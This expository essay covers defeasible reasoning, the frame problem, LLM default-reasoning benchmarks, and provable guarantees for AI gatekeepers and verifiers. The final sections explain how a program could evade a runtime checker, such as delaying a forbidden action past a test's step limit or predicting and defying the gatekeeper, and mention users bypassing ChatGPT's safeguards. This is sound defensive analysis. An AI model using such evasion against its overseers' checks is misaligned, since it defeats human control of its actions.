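Suppose the airline turns a passenger away at the gate and the flight leaves without her. The no-show rule denies her a refund and the denied-boarding rule grants her one, so ARc returned "impossible", its verdict for premises that contradict the policy. Help desk staff would give her the refund, because people read the denied-boarding rule as an exception to the no-show rule.

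In classical logic, a single exception, a case of A without B, makes "If A, then B" false, so a solver that takes both rules as true must conclude that they never conflict. It can prove from them that (deniedBoarding ∧ operated) → travelled, meaning that every passenger denied boarding on a flight that departs still travels on it. The parental-leave rules have a similar side effect. An employee with 38 hours a week and 18 months of service is eligible, and nobody on a temporary contract is eligible, so the solver concludes that her contract is not temporary, although she never mentioned it.

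More information cannot help, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that if some premises entail a conclusion, they still entail it when more are added. The AI pioneer McCarthy (1990) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* that this is because the old proof is still a proof. Everyday reasoning doesn't work like this. McCarthy gives the example of a builder who gets an order for a bird cage and plans to put a top on it, then drops the plan after learning that the bird is a penguin. "Birds fly" and the no-show rule are both defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception or a stronger rule applies.

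One can write the exception into the rule by hand:

(operated ∧ ¬travelled ∧ ¬deniedBoarding) → ¬refund

This removes the contradiction, but somebody has to rewrite the formula for every further exception in the document. It also means that a passenger who writes only that her flight left without her no longer gets an answer, because her message doesn't rule out that the airline turned her away. The help desk would assume it hadn't, because she would have mentioned it.

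### Unstated facts

That assumption is a version of the closed-world assumption, which treats as false anything that is not stated or derivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) illustrates it with a flight database. When a user asks about a direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, the program finds none and answers no. A classical solver with the same data couldn't derive an answer either way, since a list of flights doesn't entail that there are no others.

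| Question | What the records contain | Unstated means unknown | Unstated means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a direct flight from Detroit to Bologna? | a complete timetable without one | unknown | no |
| Did the airline turn this passenger away? | a message that doesn't mention it | unknown | no |
| Is this patient allergic to penicillin? | a form with the allergy section left blank | unknown | no |

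The answer "no" is right for the timetable, a reasonable guess for the passenger and dangerous for the patient. The difference is whether the records would contain the fact if it were true, which depends on who keeps them and why. A checker that applies one convention to everything will get some of these cases wrong.

The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. If the airline knows that a suitcase is in Detroit or Bologna, but not which, it can derive neither "the suitcase is in Detroit" nor "the suitcase is in Bologna". Under the assumption, both statements are then false, which contradicts what the airline knows.

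### What an action leaves unchanged

Checking a plan before anyone carries it out requires predicting the state of the world after each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows why this is difficult in classical logic. Its example has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules entail that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

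One can add statements such as "moving an object does not change its colour". Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a system with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is up to 100,000 statements. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter found a much shorter way of writing the same information. Instead of one statement for each pair of an action and a fact, he wrote one for each fact, listing everything that can change it. For colour it reads:

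An object has colour c after an action if and only if the action painted it c, or it had colour c before and the action did not paint it another colour.

About 1,000 such statements replace the 100,000, and the logic remains classical. Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that this solves only the problem of writing the information down. A program must still work through its 1,000 facts to determine which ones survived an action. The statement about colour is also true only if nothing but painting changes an object's colour. If somebody moves the object into a pot of paint, the statement entails that it keeps its old colour.

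The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus saw a wider problem behind it, which is how a robot can know which of its many beliefs to reconsider without going through them all. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update the cup's location and that of any spoon in it, but it need not reconsider the date or the room temperature. It is hard to limit the robot to relevant beliefs because relevance depends on the task. That the cup is now within reach of the pot matters when the robot is making tea, while that the shelf is now clear matters when it is cleaning the cupboard. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

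A checker can avoid part of the difficulty by reading the system's state after every action instead of predicting it. This works for a gate that checks one tool call at a time, but not when someone wants to know the outcome of a plan before it starts because its third step is irreversible.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

McCarthy's standard example of the qualification problem is the rule that turning the ignition key starts the car. The rule fails if the battery is flat, the tank is empty or somebody has removed the engine, and one can always think of another exception. In classical logic, the rule is false unless its condition excludes every exception. But nobody could use a rule with such a condition, because a driver would have to establish that the engine is present and everything else is in order before concluding that the car will start.

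Some exceptions to the rule that birds fly, such as ostriches, are easy to list in advance. McCarthy contrasts these with birds whose feet are set in concrete. Nobody would list those, but anyone who knows about flying and concrete can work out that such a bird can't fly. A rule book that handled exceptions this way would need to contain that knowledge too.

### Words without sharp edges

Even a complete list of exceptions would not settle what its words apply to. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that every general term has a core of clear cases and a margin of doubtful ones, and later called this "open texture". Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. If veterans want to mount a working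 army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out.

A solver needs vehicle(rollerSkates) to be true or false. If the translator chooses, they settle a doubtful legal question without the authority to do so. If the translator leaves it open, the solver can report one scenario in which skating breaks the rule and one in which it doesn't. This is more useful because it shows a person exactly what to decide, but it requires the translator to notice that the term is doubtful. "Operated" in the no-show rule looks clear until someone has to decide whether it covers a flight that takes off, turns round over the sea and lands where it started.

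Vagueness causes a different kind of trouble, because valid steps can lead from a clear case to an absurd one. Suppose a landlord must give reasonable notice before a visit, and everyone agrees on two things:

1. 2,880 minutes (two days) is reasonable notice.
2. If n minutes is reasonable notice, so is n − 1.

After 2,880 steps, a solver has proved that giving no notice at all is reasonable. Each step is valid, and no single use of the second premise looks wrong. A contract can block the proof by requiring at least 24 hours' notice. That rule is easy to check, but it treats a landlord who gives notice one minute late the same as one who gives none. Fuzzy logic lets statements be true to a degree, so each conclusion can be slightly less true than the one before, but someone then has to choose a precise number for how reasonable 600 minutes' notice is.

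### Logics that can withdraw a conclusion

Since about 1980 logicians have developed non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can remove old conclusions. Reiter's default logic was one of the first. It keeps classical formulas for what is certain and adds rules that apply only when nothing stands in the way. The no-show rule becomes:

If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, and "no refund" is consistent with everything else one concludes, then conclude "no refund".

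If the denied-boarding rule remains an ordinary formula, the passenger the airline turned away gets her refund. The formula entails "refund", which makes "no refund" inconsistent with the rest, so the no-show rule does not apply. A passenger who mentions no special circumstances still gets no refund.

The definition looks circular, because one must know all the conclusions to tell which rules apply. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains how Reiter made it precise. One guesses a complete set of conclusions, applies only the default rules consistent with the guess, and checks whether the result is the guessed set. Every set that passes is an "extension", a possible outcome of the theory.

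A default theory can have more than one extension. In the best-known example, the Nixon diamond, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both. If we assume that he was a pacifist, the Quaker rule applies and the Republican rule does not, so we conclude that he was a pacifist. If we assume that he was not, we conclude that he was not. Default logic gives no reason to prefer either conclusion. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and so concludes nothing about Nixon's pacifism. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe an extended version in which Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active. Here the cautious reasoner can conclude that Nixon was politically active, because that holds in every extension.

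The refund case turns into a Nixon diamond if the translator makes both rules defaults. This is a natural choice because the denied-boarding rule also has exceptions. For example, an airline might refuse a refund to a passenger it turned away for being drunk. The translator then has to rank the rules to get the right answer. Plain default logic has no ranking, and adding one can complicate the theory considerably, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The translator also needs a basis for the ranking. A more specific rule often overrides a general one, as "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly", but neither Quakers nor Republicans are a special case of the other.

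**Circumscription and the Yale shooting problem.** McCarthy's alternative, which he named circumscription, was to write rules in the form "a bird flies unless it is abnormal" and then consider only the situations in which as few things as possible are abnormal. This seemed to solve the frame problem too, by treating every change as abnormal and so assuming as few changes as possible. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University found a simple story in which it fails. A turkey named Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred.

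| | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, unloaded | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead |
| Also permitted | alive, unloaded | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive |

Loading the gun changes its state in both stories. The only other change in the expected story is that Fred dies, while in the other story it is that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Each of these changes counts as one abnormality. Neither story's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription allows both stories and does not establish that Fred dies.

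The second story arises because logical formulas also work backwards. "If the gun is loaded, shooting kills Fred" is equivalent to "if Fred survives the shot, the gun was not loaded". A program that starts by assuming Fred stays alive can therefore infer that the gun must have lost its bullet. The same backwards use of a rule led to the proof that every passenger turned away at the gate must have travelled.

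**Answer set programming.** Rules that work in one direction only avoid this. In answer set programming, which grew out of the programming language Prolog, the refund policy looks like this, with "←" for "if":

- refund ← deniedBoarding
- ¬refund ← operated, ¬travelled, not refund

The program uses two kinds of negation. "¬refund" means that the passenger is definitely not entitled to a refund, while "not refund" means only that the program cannot derive that she is. For a passenger who reports no special circumstances, the program can't derive "refund", so it concludes "¬refund". If she adds that the airline turned her away, it derives "refund", and the rule for "¬refund" no longer applies. Another exception can be added with one new line, such as "refund ← bereaved", without changing the existing ones. The program also never infers that a passenger the airline turned away must have travelled.

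The turkey also dies, as expected. The rule for the gun is "loaded after waiting ← loaded before, not unloaded after waiting". No rule can derive that the gun became unloaded, so it is still loaded when it is fired. Baral and Gelfond (2005) call this use of "not" a simple solution to the frame problem for a broad class of domains. According to Lifschitz, Reiter proposed essentially this treatment in 1980, but it remained untested and suspect for years, until researchers noticed the connection with Prolog and built fast solvers for such programs.

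The two negations also let an author choose an open or a closed world for each fact separately. An airline's rule can use "not deniedBoarding", but a hospital's rule needs "¬allergic" because the hospital must know that the patient isn't allergic. This is better than applying one convention to every fact, but the choice between "not" and "¬" can be a medical judgment, and a reviewer who can't tell them apart will miss it.

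Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code, also has built-in support for a general case followed by exceptions. An and colleagues mention it but chose classical formulas for ARc, whose language models translate existing documents without a programmer. The denied-boarding verdict is one drawback of that choice. An and colleagues report that translation repeatedly failed to recognize exceptions in another part of the document. In these cases, "impossible" was a useful warning, and people then revised the rules. A non-monotonic translation could have handled the passenger correctly, but it could also have hidden a real contradiction by treating one rule as an exception to another when the airline had made a mistake.

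### What the repairs cost

The biggest drawback of default reasoning is that its conclusions are provisional. A default proof that a passenger is not entitled to a refund may stop holding after her next message to the airline, whereas a classical proof stays valid whatever she adds. This property of classical logic is called monotonicity, and a company that wants to block forbidden actions with certainty has good reason to keep it for rules that really have no exceptions.

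Default reasoning also takes more computation in the worst case. Classical entailment between formulas built from yes/no variables is already coNP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1992 Georg Gottlob proved that default logic is harder. Deciding whether a statement holds in some extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether it holds in all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete. As far as anyone knows, these problems would remain hard even for a program that could answer every classical question instantly, because it would still have to search a huge number of possible extensions. Thomas Eiter and Gottlob showed in 1993 that circumscription is about as hard. For answer set programs with a single conclusion per rule, like the one about refunds, finding an answer set is only NP-complete, the same as the satisfiability problem that ordinary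 solvers routinely handle.

These are worst cases, and a refund policy is far from them. For a policy with more than a thousand rules, deciding which rules are exceptions to which others would probably be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

Paraconsistent logic solves a different problem by preventing a contradiction from implying every other statement. A checker using it could accept both refund rules as they stand and report that the passenger is both entitled and not entitled to a refund, without drawing arbitrary conclusions from that contradiction. Containing contradictions this way is useful in a large database that merges several sources. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) mentions a theoretical framework by Allen and colleagues that uses paraconsistent logic to combine language models with formal reasoning. But somebody still has to rank the rules to determine whether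 the passenger gets her refund.

### Uncertain premises

The conclusion of a valid argument can be improbable even when each premise is very probable. If an argument depends on 100 independent premises and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the premises aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if the errors always occur together, and 0 if no two ever do, because 100 separate 1% chances of error add up to 100%. A solver removes doubt about the inferences, but doubt about the premises and their translation into logic still accumulates.

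Probabilistic logic is meant to track this by attaching probabilities to formulas. If A has a probability of 0.9, and so does "if A, then B" in the classical sense, then the probability of B must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. Such ranges widen quickly over a long argument. Exact probabilities require a full probability model, which for 20 yes/no facts can take 2²⁰ − 1 numbers, more than a million. Bayesian networks reduce this count by recording which facts directly influence which others, but someone still has to supply the numbers, and exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard.

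Probability handles exceptions well. "Birds fly with probability 0.9" and "penguins fly with probability 0" don't contradict each other, and new evidence can lower a probability or raise it. By the end of the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilistic methods were clearly preferable to non-monotonic logic for many applications. McCarthy objected that nobody had worked out which probabilistic statements should replace a rule like "birds fly". The problem is more basic for a refund policy, because the passenger's entitlement doesn't depend on how often people in her position are entitled.

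### Must a rational reasoner be consistent?

Uncertainty also raises doubts about consistency as an ideal. Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win, and each is 99.9% certain to lose. Someone who believes every statement that is at least 99% certain therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win. A solver given these 1,001 statements returns "unsat", though it would return "sat" if any one were removed.

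David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) is harder to dismiss. A historian has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that some errors no doubt remain, as they do in every long book. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable, more so than a colleague who claims his book has no errors.

Philosophers have given three main answers. Kyburg kept all the beliefs and gave up the principle that anyone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B". This avoids the contradiction, but ordinary arguments combine premises all the time, so one would need some other account of when this is allowed. Others say that one should believe only that ticket 1 will very probably lose, not that it will lose. This is plausible for lotteries, but the historian has examined the evidence for each claim, and if that is not enough for belief, people believe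 very little. The third answer is that a rational person has degrees of confidence, which need only obey the laws of probability. One can then be 99.9% confident that each ticket will lose and still be certain that one will win.

Whichever answer is right, the historian should keep her preface. A language model that has answered 1,000 questions should also keep warning that some of its answers are probably wrong, even though the warning makes its output inconsistent. It is reasonable to require consistent premises within a single argument, since contradictory premises give its conclusion no support, but requiring consistency across everything a system has ever asserted would reward overconfidence.

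### Cyc

McCarthy hoped for a database of general facts about the world that any program could use. The most determined attempt to build one is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Employees wrote common-sense knowledge into it by hand, including the facts that people who have died stay dead and that a glass of water should be carried upright. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and other assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years.

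Lenat's team found that a collection of this size could not be consistent as a whole. For example, there are no vampires, but Dracula is a vampire. They divided the knowledge into "microtheories", such as one for the real world and another for Bram Stoker's novel, and required only that each be internally consistent. McCarthy had proposed something similar, with formulas stating that a sentence holds in a particular context. Cyc, the largest project to use logic for common sense, also gave up monotonicity. Most of its rules are defeasible, and where they conflict, it compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

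Cyc had paying customers, including a hospital that used it to find patients for medical studies. But it never became the general store of common sense that Lenat intended, which would be able to learn the rest by reading. Most of it is proprietary, and outsiders have published few tests, so it is hard to say how close it came. In 2023, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models, which had learned a great deal of common sense from text without anyone encoding it by hand.

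### Do language models remove the obstacle?

A language model can spare people the work of writing millions of rules. It can supply facts when an argument needs them, such as that penguins don't fly or that airlines sometimes turn passengers away, as it does in VeriCoT, the step-by-step checker. But if a classical solver receives "all birds fly" as a premise, adding a penguin that doesn't fly produces a contradiction, whether a person or a model wrote the premise. The model would have to supply rules with the right exceptions, or withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up.

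Language models have often read such rules too strictly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, and found that most either failed to distinguish a reasonable default conclusion from a strict proof or treated statements like "birds fly" as if they had no exceptions. A translator that made the second mistake would produce the formulas that made ARc reject the passenger. Asking the better models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by 11 points on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the scoring is debatable. For example, from "adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license", a model was supposed to infer by default that Mary isn't an adult. Mixtral 8x7B said no, which is defensible because many adults don't have a license.

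*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether nine models revise their conclusions when they receive new information. It gave them rules about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so that memorized facts would not help, then revealed new information one piece at a time. After each piece, the models were asked whether a conclusion still held. GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time when the new information defeated a default rule behind a conclusion it had accepted. It did far better when properties passed down a hierarchy of categories, as from birds to penguins.

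GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95% of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer in only 20% of these cases. A checker that compared the model's classification with its answer would catch many such mistakes.

With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting updates than on defeating ones, but turning thinking on reduced the gap to about one point. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a gap of 67 points, so reasoning may not be enough to solve the problem.

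A harder test uses formal rules, exceptions and priorities. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) presents 1,440 generated problems of twelve kinds, such as working out which claims survive all objections, or adding a rule that defeats a given claim. The best of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely, and the next best solved 62.9%. The 18 did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Several models got most of an answer right but rarely all of it. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness when determining the status of a list of claims, but only 35.8% of its answers had no errors.

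The method of ranking arguments also mattered. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the problems that ranked arguments by their last default rule, and 71.8% of those that ranked them by their weakest element. The two sets contained different problems, so the comparison is only rough. Both methods are reasonable but can produce different winners, so a company that wanted to check defeasible arguments would have to choose one.

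Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with their checker's verdicts as the reward. The share of new problems it solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Little of this improvement carried over to defeasible reasoning in ordinary language. On one such test, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence warranted it, before or after training.

ArgGYM shows that a program can check defeasible reasoning as strictly as a classical solver checks proofs. Two separately written programs agreed on the status of every claim in all 11,400 cases compared. But in almost all the tasks, the rules, exceptions and priorities were already written in symbols, unlike those in a real refund policy. Only one task required the model to translate a description into formal rules, and the description was in carefully controlled English.

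Developers can also give a language model the formal rules and let it use its own judgment. In VERAFI, a system for questions about company finances, Akinfaderin and Subramanian put rules that Amazon's tool had formalized into the model's instructions instead of checking the answers against them. Accuracy was 94.7%, 4.3 percentage points higher than for the same system without the rules. A model that reads the rules this way can recognize an exception that the formulas miss, but it can also ignore a rule that has no exceptions, with no solver to catch the error.

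With a language model, nobody has to write down every exception in advance, but somebody still has to judge whether the model made the right assumptions in a particular case. This is easiest when the answer states its assumptions, as in "You are not entitled to a refund, unless the airline refused to let you board." A classical solver can help produce such an answer because it can report the scenario in which a plain "no" would be wrong. Choosing which of the countless possible exceptions to mention is the qualification problem again, and here a language model's ability to estimate which exceptions usually matter is more useful than a solver's completeness.

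## What can and cannot be proved about a program's future behaviour

Most of the checks described so far examine something a system has already produced, such as an answer or a proposed payment. A company that gives an AI agent access to its bank account might want a proof, before the agent starts work, that no payment will ever go out without approval. A gate that blocks unapproved payments can make this provable, because the rule concerns only the agent's own actions. Many important rules concern the consequences of those actions, and proving that an agent will never injure anyone also requires knowing which of its actions lead to injuries.

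### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose equipping AI systems with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least proves a limit on the probability that it fails

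Suppose a driverless car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It covers 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking. If every obstacle in the world model is visible from at least 20 metres away, a verifier can prove that the car always stops in time. On ice, where the car slows by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 30 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but its premise about braking is false, so the car can hit someone.

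Supporters argue that testing alone will never be enough for dangerous systems. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and failures became rare only after engineers understood the theory. A world model also puts a developer's assumptions in writing, where a regulator can dispute them. Countries or companies that distrust each other could check the same proof.

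The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks as n grows, just as the chance that every premise is true shrinks as an argument gets longer, and someone still has to justify the value of ε.

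The second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so good enough world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way something could go wrong. The system's predictions may also be encoded in a network that nobody can inspect.

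The third argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. This is true and probably the best argument for the proposal, but it is a better reason to call the result a conditional estimate than to call it a guarantee.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing all the ways a person might behave, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in each case. If the list for the car includes a child running out three metres ahead, the car can't be proved safe at that speed. Leaving that case off the list might make a proof possible, but the proof wouldn't show that the car would avoid the child.

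### The gap between the model and the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that bugs would not make the program fail, but they proved nothing about parachutes, dust or defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80%.

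Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. A commenter replied that nobody had proposed such a proof, since Dalrymple and colleagues wanted machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Both have a point, because the proposal includes both ideas. Proving that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known ones is a realistic goal. But the proposal also describes an AI system that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, which requires the biology Dickson says we lack.

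In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular software-testing tool, says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that effort listing the threats directly and asking why each would or wouldn't happen.

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, defends the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. He wants to design software and hardware that provably leak no keys and have no security holes. A sceptic in the same discussion accepts that this is achievable, but says that proving a program harmless to *others* is a different task. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule that out, the proof would need a description of every server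 the program might contact, including its undiscovered bugs.

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice has moved in Omohundro's direction. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, started the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple in 2024. It was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". By May 2026, the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from adapting machine-learning models to building tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027.

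Software is a sensible place to start because a program's surroundings are often other programs, which can be described exactly. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carries people.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Even if the world model is perfect, or the rule concerns only what the program itself does, some things cannot be proved, for reasons logicians discovered in the 1930s.

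First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is" to words such as "and" and "not". If premises in this logic entail a conclusion, a proof exists, and a program that tries every possible proof will eventually find it. If they don't, the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no other method can always determine whether premises entail a conclusion. Given enough time, a solver can therefore confirm every valid argument, but it cannot identify every invalid one. This is one reason the solver Z3 sometimes returns "unknown".

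Turing's argument concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. If a program called Oracle could always answer this correctly, one could write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses Oracle to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if Oracle outputs yes and stops if Oracle outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, either output from Oracle is wrong, so Oracle cannot exist.

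In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends on what a program computes rather than how its text is written. No program can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, conclude that robots don't escape this result, even though a robot keeps interacting with its surroundings and always produces its next action in finite time. Under their assumptions, no module can read any robot's program and tell whether the robot will always obey a given set of laws or ethical rules. Whichever module an observer uses, someone can design a robot that the module misjudges. One of the assumptions is that some situations leave the robot a real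 choice between an action the observer approves of and one the observer doesn't, and it is in these situations that predicting the robot's behaviour matters most.

### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies these results to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and take as long as it likes, but it must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The simplest rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The proof that no gatekeeper can certify every safe program and no unsafe one is short:

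1. Take any program M. Write a new program that runs M internally, with no visible effects, and opens the safe if M stops.
2. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops.
3. Suppose the gatekeeper's rules supplied evidence for every safe program and for no unsafe one. Then for every M that never stops, a search through all possible evidence would eventually confirm that it never stops.
4. If M does stop, running it confirms that. Doing both at once would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

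M can be a puzzle of any difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it or found an exception, although computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A program that goes through the even numbers and opens the safe at the first exception is a few lines long and easy to read. But it is harmless only if the conjecture is true. When Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, it did not open the safe. If someone proves the conjecture, a gatekeeper can approve this program, but its author can then write another based on a different open problem.

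The gatekeeper can still confirm every violation of this rule, because once a program has opened the safe, a finite record proves it. With two other rules it can't confirm all the violations either:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | yes | no |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | no | no |
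| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

If two versions of the report contain different words in the same place, that proves the leak. If one version has stopped halfway while the other continues, that doesn't prove a leak, because the first may just be slow. A request that has gone unanswered for a year might still be answered tomorrow, and the requests answered so far don't show that the next one will be answered.

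Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a visible behaviour in every program that has it only if a finite record settles the matter, whatever the program does later. This suggests writing rules that the start of the record can establish, such as "publishes a signed approval before its first action". No finite record can establish "never acts without permission", because the program could still act without it later.

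Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, one can write a program, only slightly longer than the rulebook, that searches for its own approval under those rules, opens the safe if it finds it, and otherwise does nothing. If the rulebook approved this program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. The rulebook therefore never approves it, so the program never opens the safe and is safe but uncertified.

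### What a time limit changes

If every program must finish within an hour, the gatekeeper can always find out whether a program tries to open the safe by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any prediction about such a program that comes well before the hour is up will be wrong.

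Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight gatekeepers and tried eight time limits. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full time limit was always right. The other seven, including one that simulated it for half the limit and one that searched its code for the forbidden operation, were always wrong.

Real computers have finite memory, so running any program on them until it repeats an earlier state would in principle show whether it is safe. In practice, this often takes too long to be useful. A program with just 100 bits of memory can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, and going through them at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years.

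### Programs written so that one can prove things about them

These theorems concern gatekeepers that must judge every possible program correctly. Omohundro replies to people who cite the halting problem that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. This is right, and Pérez-Acle agrees. We can tell that a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will stop, even though Turing proved that no general method can decide this for every program. The gatekeeper can refuse the program about Goldbach's conjecture, and the refusal doesn't affect a company that needs its assistant to add up invoices.

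Pérez-Acle states exactly when this works. Let P be all the programs that comply with the rule, and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs a set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do its job exactly when some such A is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether something belongs to A. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, it is enough that it can confirm every member of A. It doesn't matter which programs fall between O and P. Linux, for example, accepts small extension programs into the core of the operating system only if its verifier can prove them safe. With "proof-carrying code", the programmer supplies the proof and the gatekeeper only checks it.

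Such a gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on all miniature programs with three, four and five states, which are simple enough to classify exactly. The crudest safe list, which admits only programs that don't contain the forbidden operation, admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five, though a better list would admit more.

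Simulations on 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions each suggest that difficult cases are rare unless someone creates them. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe within a few steps. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and a 128-step test missed none.

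For the rule about secrets, however, longer tests stopped helping. Between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, failed the test however long it ran. Each one Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless report at two different speeds, so the two versions never matched when compared.

These error rates exclude programs whose true status Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle, and those may include the hardest ones. Tests on random instructions are also a poor guide to an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper, since it could easily write a program that waits 129 steps. Where such systems are expected, the gatekeeper should require a proof rather than rely on a trial run.

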